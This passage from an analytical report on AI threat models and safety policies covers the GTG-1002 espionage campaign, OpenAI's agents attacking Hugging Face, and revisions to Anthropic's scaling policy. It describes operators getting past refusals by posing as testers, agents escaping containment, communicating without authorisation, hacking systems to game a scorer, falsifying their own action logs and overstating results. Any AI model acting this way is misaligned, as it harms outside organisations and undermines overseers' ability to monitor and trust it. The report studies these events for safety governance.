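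The proposed measure of capability is less convincing. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. For an agent, they presumably wouldn't reflect the effect of better tools either. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

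## Threat intelligence that changed threat models: an espionage campaign and the Hugging Face attack

A threat model is partly guesswork about what attackers will do and how systems will fail. Developers have to correct it when events turn out differently, and threat intelligence is the evidence they use. Two events tested the assumptions behind cyber thresholds. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that spies had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test, though nobody had asked them to.

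### Espionage with a coding agent

Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number of them. To avoid refusals, the operators told Claude they were testing clients' defences for a security firm, and split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless.

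Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, testing flaws and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in perhaps four to six times per campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning to breaking in.

This matters most for the number of attempts in the expected-loss formula. If staff time is a group's only limit, an agent that takes over 80% of the work lets the same people run five times as many operations ($1/0.2$), and one that takes over 90% lets them run ten times as many ($1/0.1$). The real gain was probably smaller. Scripts could already do some of the tactical steps quickly, so an agent that takes over 80% of those steps may save less than 80% of the hours. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work,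 so people had to check its claims.

Even with a smaller gain, the campaign challenges several assumptions about attackers. Safety frameworks include little about highly skilled groups, but such groups can be short of labour, and GTG-1002 apparently used Claude to save it. The group also relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools rather than new malware. A developer that tested only whether its model could discover zero-days might therefore judge the model safe even if it could run a campaign like this one.

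The agent also worked with less human direction than in a case Anthropic had described in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. A threat model in which AI mainly gives advice would miss most of what happened in the later campaign.

Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups could now carry out similar attacks. That may be true, but the campaign is weak evidence for it because its operators had state backing and had built their own system for directing Claude.

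Outside security researchers doubted the 90% figure. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, Dan Goodin quoted Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Others compared Claude to hacking toolkits that have automated parts of attacks for years, and noted that the group had broken into few of its targets. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that let other defenders look for the same attacker.

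Anthropic shared some evidence privately. During a ten-day investigation, it banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its public report describes the campaign's stages but leaves out the victims' names, the full logs and the method for calculating the 80% to 90% figure. Outside researchers can therefore use the report to add a kind of attack to a threat model, but not to quantify it.

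It is unclear how much the campaign affected Anthropic's own threshold. When Zhang surveyed developers' policies in April 2026, five months after the report, Anthropic's policy still had no description of a cyber attacker.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. It had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but the isolation failed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 production workers in Hugging Face's dataset-processing service. They also gained administrator access to a server cluster and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By 19 July, other agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research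 clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the non-profit Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorized way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same investigation, put GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%.

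The agents were trying to pass the test, and when some of its tasks turned out to be impossible, many looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The attack did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

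Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to take part. Others had the same doubts but carried on after another agent wrote "GO". OpenAI had not trained its agents well enough to question instructions from one another, and a test of one agent working alone would not reveal that weakness.

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July.

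OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. OpenAI paused cyber evaluations after an outage in early July, then resumed them on 7 July, a day before agents regained internet access.

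The attack is useful evidence for setting cyber thresholds because it happened outside a simulation. Many practice networks have no defenders, but Hugging Face had a security team that detected and stopped the intrusion, though only after the agents had got far into its systems. The agents were helped by working credentials that users had left exposed online, so the attack is not a clean test of how a model performs against a well-protected company.

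### Harm before any release decision

The two cases differ in almost every part of the threat model.

| Part | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A state-sponsored group | OpenAI's own agents, with no malicious user |
| Access | Customer accounts with Anthropic | A test inside OpenAI, with reduced safeguards |
| Aim | Stolen information | A passing score |
| Target | About thirty chosen organisations | Whatever seemed useful for the test |
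| Stage | After release | Before release, mostly by a model not meant for release |

OpenAI's framework was better suited to the first case. It required safeguards against severe harm during development only for Critical models, regardless of plans for release. The research model was not being prepared for release, so no release decision would have triggered a review of what it might do. The framework also had no threshold for long-range autonomy that could have triggered one.

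OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. It covered the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, which OpenAI considered its riskiest work, but not in these evaluations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. This reasoning is circular, because OpenAI decided how closely to watch the evaluation by guessing at the capability it was meant to measure.

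OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who investigated an alert let the run continue.

The safeguards on customers' agents would also have helped. In a later test, OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT setup and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. But reducing 700 attackers by a factor of 100 would still leave seven, and one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others. OpenAI also can't keep every safeguard on during a capability test, so the test environment has to be safe even if the model behaves badly.

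Legislation can have the same gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July, citing the incident as an example. The bill would require developers to report certain serious events, but only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft predated the incident's disclosure. As written, it would probably not have required a report about the Hugging Face attack, even though the attack harmed a company that had no part in the test.

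The damage was also far below what OpenAI's framework counts as severe. A developer that revised its thresholds only after severe harm would not have revised them after this attack. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which seems right, because the same failure could do much more damage if the model were more capable or the target were, for example, a hospital.

### Requirements at each stage

By November, OpenAI had divided a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The table combines OpenAI's description with details from IT之家.

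| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated test systems, with no live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, company code and infrastructure | Alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' computers and data | The same, with safeguards suited to public use |

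OpenAI relies on containment in research because it cannot yet be confident that a model in training will behave well. Once employees use the model for real work, containment has to loosen and the model's behaviour matters more. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use. The test is a full trigger because access depends on the result, and it applies whether or not the company is planning a release.

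OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research systems or contact agents they should not be able to reach. These tests cover the failure that occurred in July, including the way agents cooperated. Once staff decide to stop a workload, a central control can cut off further output within 35 seconds. The decision is now the slower step and can take up to half an hour after a severe alert.

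It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have done anyway. The company told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its finding about Astra's Critical capability was another reason for them. A third source of evidence was a model built for long tasks, which OpenAI described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before it disclosed its role in the attack. During limited internal use, this model had failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

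### Safety cases before training continues

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before continuing frontier reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases normally concern deployment. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would make the argument earlier, while the model is still changing and nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. They would have to argue that training will stay safe even if the model turns out more capable than expected.

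The argument would rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with limits that block further progress. Each measure responds to something that happened in July. For instance, METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts.

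Several senior managers would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The people responsible for training would also be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. The automatic pause is perhaps the most useful rule, because it makes stopping the default. The individual veto lets a lone sceptic stop the run even if the other reviewers disagree, but all the reviewers work for the company and rely on much the same information.

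The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, but the attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation. A safety case for training might have revealed the increase in cheating that OpenAI later found in the research model's training runs, but it wouldn't necessarily have covered the evaluation. OpenAI's separate monitoring rule does cover evaluations that involve tools. A complete requirement would add a safety case for any test run with a powerful agent's safeguards switched off.

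OpenAI concedes that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power when each new generation of models behaves in new ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the proposal might not be enough, but that fully implementing it would greatly improve on what developers do now.

### How developers share what they learn

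A developer sees only the misuse that happens on its own systems. If a group uses one company's model to find targets and another's to write malware, each company may see activity that looks fairly harmless. Developers can also miss failures that their rivals have already found.

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A member that discovered a new way around safeguards could warn the others before they suffered the same attack. Because sharing is voluntary and outsiders see little of it, it is hard to judge how well the agreement works. Some organizations that need the information, such as Hugging Face, are also not members.

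Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on how criminals and states have misused their models. These reports help other developers think of new threat scenarios, but they include only the cases that each company detected and chose to disclose. A rise in reported attacks may mean that attackers are using AI more or that the company has got better at catching them.

Direct contact between the affected companies can be much more useful, as it was in the Hugging Face investigation. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already detected the theft of two of these credentials and replaced them, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. When the companies compared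 their evidence, they quickly established that they were investigating the same attack.

According to OpenAI's first disclosure and later updates (OpenAI, 2026), the company also reported the software flaws its agents had found to the vendor, notified other services whose accounts the agents had used, and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work.

Governments can give companies information they lack, such as intelligence about a group's aims and earlier operations. Anthropic worked with the authorities during the GTG-1002 investigation. In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily report AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities to the agency. Governments also test some models themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Astra.

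These channels carry mostly news about attacks and much less about what each company does to prevent them. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said it had paused training, which hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. Requiring members to show one another how they meet the standards might help.

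### What companies withhold

Some secrecy protects potential victims. Attackers who read about an unpatched flaw can exploit it, so companies normally tell the software's maker first. OpenAI's first disclosure did not name the software whose flaws its agents had used to reach the internet, but the company named it a week later. This kind of secrecy can end once users have installed the fix, because the details are then much less dangerous.

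Developers can withhold information indefinitely for commercial reasons. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be quoted verbatim in the public version. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also removed some figures, including details about the length of the transcripts. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR said otherwise. But another developer might want to know how long an agent worked before it began attacking other systems, to help it decide when to stop its own agents.

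Companies also have legal reasons to say little. A detailed account of missed warnings could help a victim or regulator prove negligence. OpenAI's lawyers hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help them investigate, an arrangement that can help keep some findings confidential under US law. OpenAI didn't say in its report whether legal risk affected what it left out.

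METR's investigation also had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed to the scope in advance. They studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's plans to prevent another. They also left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that it made some editing and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

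On the forum LessWrong, where a copy of the report appears as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested that the law require this for incidents above a set level of severity.

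METR can reasonably reply that OpenAI took part voluntarily, gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they needed more data, and that a hostile investigation might have got less. But anyone revising a threshold most needs to know why the safeguards failed, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that. A legal right to investigate would be most valuable on that question, since a company has the strongest reasons to be guarded about its own mistakes.

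### Which findings should change a threshold

Developers need a rule for revising threat models because new evidence tends to arrive when acting on it is inconvenient. A workable rule depends on which part of the model the evidence contradicts.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone caused harm, or came close, with a model less capable than the threshold assumes | Lower the threshold |
| Harm, or a near miss, came from an actor or at a stage that no rule covers | Add a trigger |
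| A report is unconfirmed, or a model behaved in an unexpected way without clear danger | Run a new test by a fixed date, with temporary precautions |

A capability threshold depends on an estimate of how much harm a given ability will cause. If confirmed attacks show that the estimate was too low, the threshold has to come down. In the earlier invented example, when attempts doubled, the highest acceptable success rate fell from 3% to 1.5%. Confirmation should come from evidence that the developer didn't produce alone, such as victims' records or another company's logs.

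By that standard, the GTG-1002 report justified adding skilled groups that are short of labour to the threat model and running a new test. A developer could measure how many practice operations an experienced team completes in a week with and without an agent. If the team completed three times as many with the agent, the developer would have a better basis for lowering its threshold than Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90%. Until it had the results, it could watch more closely for accounts that run many operations at once.

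The Hugging Face attack showed the need for new triggers. A lower cyber threshold would have added safeguards at release, but the harm arose elsewhere. A better rule would require containment and monitoring whenever a powerful agent runs with reduced safeguards, and a halt whenever agents communicate or reach the internet without permission. The halt should apply even if no one has been harmed and staff think the agent can't do damage.

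New tests need a deadline because without one a developer can keep studying a problem while the risky work continues. OpenAI's internal team saw the first signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the company had given itself two weeks to explain those signs or stop the runs, it would have had to decide by mid-June. If a rule had made unauthorized communication a reason to halt, the on-call staff on 27 June would not have had to judge whether the evaluation could safely continue.

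## Anthropic's revised policy and thresholds that depend on rivals

A rule that forces a developer to halt puts it at a disadvantage if its competitors have no such rule. Anthropic had such a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which in 2023 was the first safety framework published by an AI company. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the rule with commitments that depend on what other developers do. OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its own requirements in response to a rival. By the end of November, the heads of both companies were proposing thresholds that would apply to all leading developers.

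### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, matched each level to capability thresholds. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

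If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the policy required it to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic could use interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the required security was in place.

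The promise was less firm at higher levels of capability. Anthropic expected that a model able to give substantial help to a state weapons programme would need ASL-4 safeguards, but it had not yet defined them. A footnote also let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

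Version 2.2 also had no cyber threshold that would require safeguards once reached. The Frontier Model Forum included Anthropic's wording about sophisticated, destructive attacks in its comparison of thresholds, but Anthropic listed this only as a capability to investigate.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals do not.

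The new policy requires two kinds of document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. By April it had met two of them, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

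Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. For each threat model, Anthropic describes the evidence, the mitigations and the remaining risk, and explains why it believes the benefits justify that risk. The reports address some of the harm that can occur before release, which OpenAI's framework largely missed before the Hugging Face attack. But Anthropic may publish its analysis of a riskier internal model up to 30 days after identifying the risk, so the analysis isn't a condition for using the model.

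Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, contains the commitments about rivals that the table summarizes. The delays apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
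| Strong evidence that all rivals with such models, or about to have them, can make this argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A rival has such a model with weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | Use its best judgement |

If a rival adopts a much better mitigation that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Anthropic also remains free to pause in any other situation, which version 3.1 made explicit.

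Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause unless it had the required security or invoked the exception for a reckless rival. Now it may continue unless it has good evidence that one of the first two situations applies, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to know. Anthropic can therefore decide for itself when it is uncertain about competitors, whereas uncertainty about a model used to count in favour of caution.

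### Anthropic's reasons

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) argued that parts of its original plan had worked. Staff had built better classifiers because they needed to meet ASL-3, and the company applied that standard to relevant models from May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version.

Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Yet the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies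 finished. Meanwhile, US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and away from regulation.

Anthropic's other concern was that it might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. It cited a RAND report that found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models.

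The ambiguity of the tests is a weak reason for dropping the pause. Version 2.2 already had a rule for ambiguous cases, and Anthropic says it took a precautionary approach and found ASL-3 manageable. Ambiguity mainly made it harder to persuade others. The case for the change depends much more on the higher levels, where Anthropic might have had to pause for years while its rivals continued.

### Whether the thresholds still commit Anthropic to anything

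Critics object that a threshold without a firm consequence commits nobody to anything. Suppose Anthropic develops a highly capable model while a rival with weak safeguards is a month behind. Anthropic has to analyse the risk and publish its findings, but the policy doesn't require it to stop, however bad they are. Companies are most tempted to take risks when competition is most intense, as it is here, so a rule that no longer applies then does little to restrain them.

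In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection would stand even if the new policy were better written than the old one, because those people can't undo their decisions and have less reason to trust the next promise. Mowshowitz expects the new policy to have some influence on Anthropic, but considers flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle.

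The Centre for the Governance of AI replies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It adds that the effect of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The footnote in version 2.2 strengthens this reply, since the old promise already had an exception for the case that worries critics most.

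Anthropic has also accepted a delay that its policy did not require. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if the improvements are insufficient in January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

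The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up some speed for safety, but weak evidence that the policy constrains the company, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether the improvements are sufficient. The critics seem right that the new policy binds Anthropic less. But for the higher levels, the alternative may have been a promise that Anthropic expected to break, which would not have protected anyone either. A better compromise would have kept the mandatory pause for ASL-3, which Anthropic had shown it could meet, and made only the higher levels conditional. Anthropic plans to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but the new policy does not specify what happens if it fails to.

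### The thresholds in use

None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 covers cyberattacks, even though attackers had used Anthropic's coding agent in the 2025 espionage campaign.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends that every developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, for people with basic technical training | ASL-3 protections or better, including classifiers, vetted access and security controls | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
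| A substitute for the few specialists who could design a new weapon of this kind | ASL-3 protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detection and response | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Systems with enough access and ability that they could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe | Risk Reports on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | The systems will not carry out such sabotage |
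| Full automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research | Records of all critical development work, alignment assessments, security research and external review | Neither outsiders backed by leading states, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic's recommendations are more demanding than its own plan, especially for new weapons. It recommends security that would withstand well-resourced attackers, but for itself it promises protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, a standard it designed against non-state attackers.

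The threshold for new weapons nevertheless has a fixed baseline. Anthropic asks whether the model would let a well-funded team do what would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists if the best AI models were still those of 2023. A rival's release therefore cannot make this threshold harder to reach. Rivals affect only what Anthropic must do after it crosses a threshold.

Decisions about misalignment rely on judgement too. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the old thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Claude Fable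 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is sensible if the new model is no more capable and the first rating was sound. It saves evaluators from starting again with every release. But an error in the first rating carries over to every later rating based on it, so the first rating needs the closest scrutiny.

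Anthropic has found the automated research threshold particularly hard to define, and has revised it twice since February. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. AI progress at twice its normal rate, probably because of automation, also crosses the threshold.

Twice the rate means two years' progress in one year. If better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, twice the rate would multiply it by $9^2 = 81$, not 18. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. These conditions rule out a brief jump after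 one good model, or a jump caused mostly by hiring and new data centres.

In July, Anthropic clarified that AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools brought it back to that usual rate. The threshold would not be crossed because the observed rate would be unchanged. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating out of control. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement. But the same threshold determines when Anthropic's commitments to delay apply and when external review can become mandatory. A narrower definition therefore postpones those obligations, even if AI systems already do much of the research.

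The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If an argument about rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees parts of the policy, must also approve the report. The trust can also request an external review at any time. The company can still openly use a competitor's carelessness to justify a decision, but these rules make it harder for executives to do so without scrutiny.

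### How rivals can raise the accepted risk

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saw the update as part of an accelerating race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said it showed that nothing the company said about safety was "carved in stone".

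A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Company A sets a limit of \$100 million on the yearly loss that criminals could cause with its model, and releases a model at that limit. Company B is less careful and releases one that allows \$150 million. Company A reasons that criminals can use B's model instead, so A's own stricter safeguards prevent very little. It raises its limit to \$150 million for its next model. Company B then raises its limit to \$225 million, again 50% above A's, and A raises its own to match.

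After five releases, the limit at A, the supposedly careful company, has more than doubled to \$225 million, though nobody ever decided that amount was acceptable. A has never released a model more dangerous than one already on the market, and none of its releases added any risk over B's model.

Anthropic's Risk Reports would make this drift easier to see. The company has to report the remaining risk in absolute terms, even if its own share is small. It also has to explain how it compared itself with rivals and what it did to encourage regulation. In the example, readers would see the figure rise from \$100 million to \$225 million instead of seeing zero every time, but the company could still release the model.

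A fixed limit stops the drift at company A, but it may not reduce the total harm. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI agents, half from A and half from B. Each year, A's agents cause a serious accident at 1% of its customers and B's at 3%, so there are 20 accidents a year. If A withholds its agent and all its customers switch to B, there will be 30. Withholding the agent reduces accidents only if more than two thirds of A's customers wait instead of switching, assuming the firms that wait have no accidents.

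This argument works better for some harms than for others. Criminals probably already prefer the model with the weakest safeguards, so few of them would need to move if A withdrew. Other risks arise inside the developer. If A stops training a model that might break out of its test environment, B does not become more likely to have the same accident unless B speeds up in response. A company that cites its rivals should therefore have to show, for each threat model, that the harm would move elsewhere.

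A company's restraint may also influence its rivals. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and job applicants or customers then push other companies to copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but worries that it also encourages companies to race towards more powerful AI. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so it would not reassure him if others copied them.

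### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A threshold that applied to every developer would remove much of the reason for these exceptions. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people's own capabilities grew.

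OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text, as measured by its perplexity. If $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score.

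Perplexity is useful for this purpose because developers can measure it during pretraining, long before release. Compute can also be measured then, but perplexity reflects better algorithms as well. It is only loosely connected to harm, since a model can predict text well without being good at breaking into networks, for example. Perplexity also doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning and better tools, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep making its agents more powerful.

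Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2, although both models predicted the word equally well. Measuring uncertainty per character would fix this, but developers would also have to use the same test text, and a model that had seen the text in training would score too well.

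An independent body could keep a secret test text and run every model on it, which would also help with verification. But the body would need access to each model's raw probabilities, often before release, and OpenAI has not proposed who should have that access.

The condition for crossing a limit is even less settled. OpenAI wants to tie the first limit to how well people can monitor a model, and Pachocki's example of a milestone for crossing it is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, developers could agree on a maximum capability and still disagree about when they may exceed it.

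### Amodei's proposal for a law

A few hours before OpenAI's November essay, Amodei published five principles for legislation that would apply only to developers at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, with power for the authorities to block a release, a training run or internal use.
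- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

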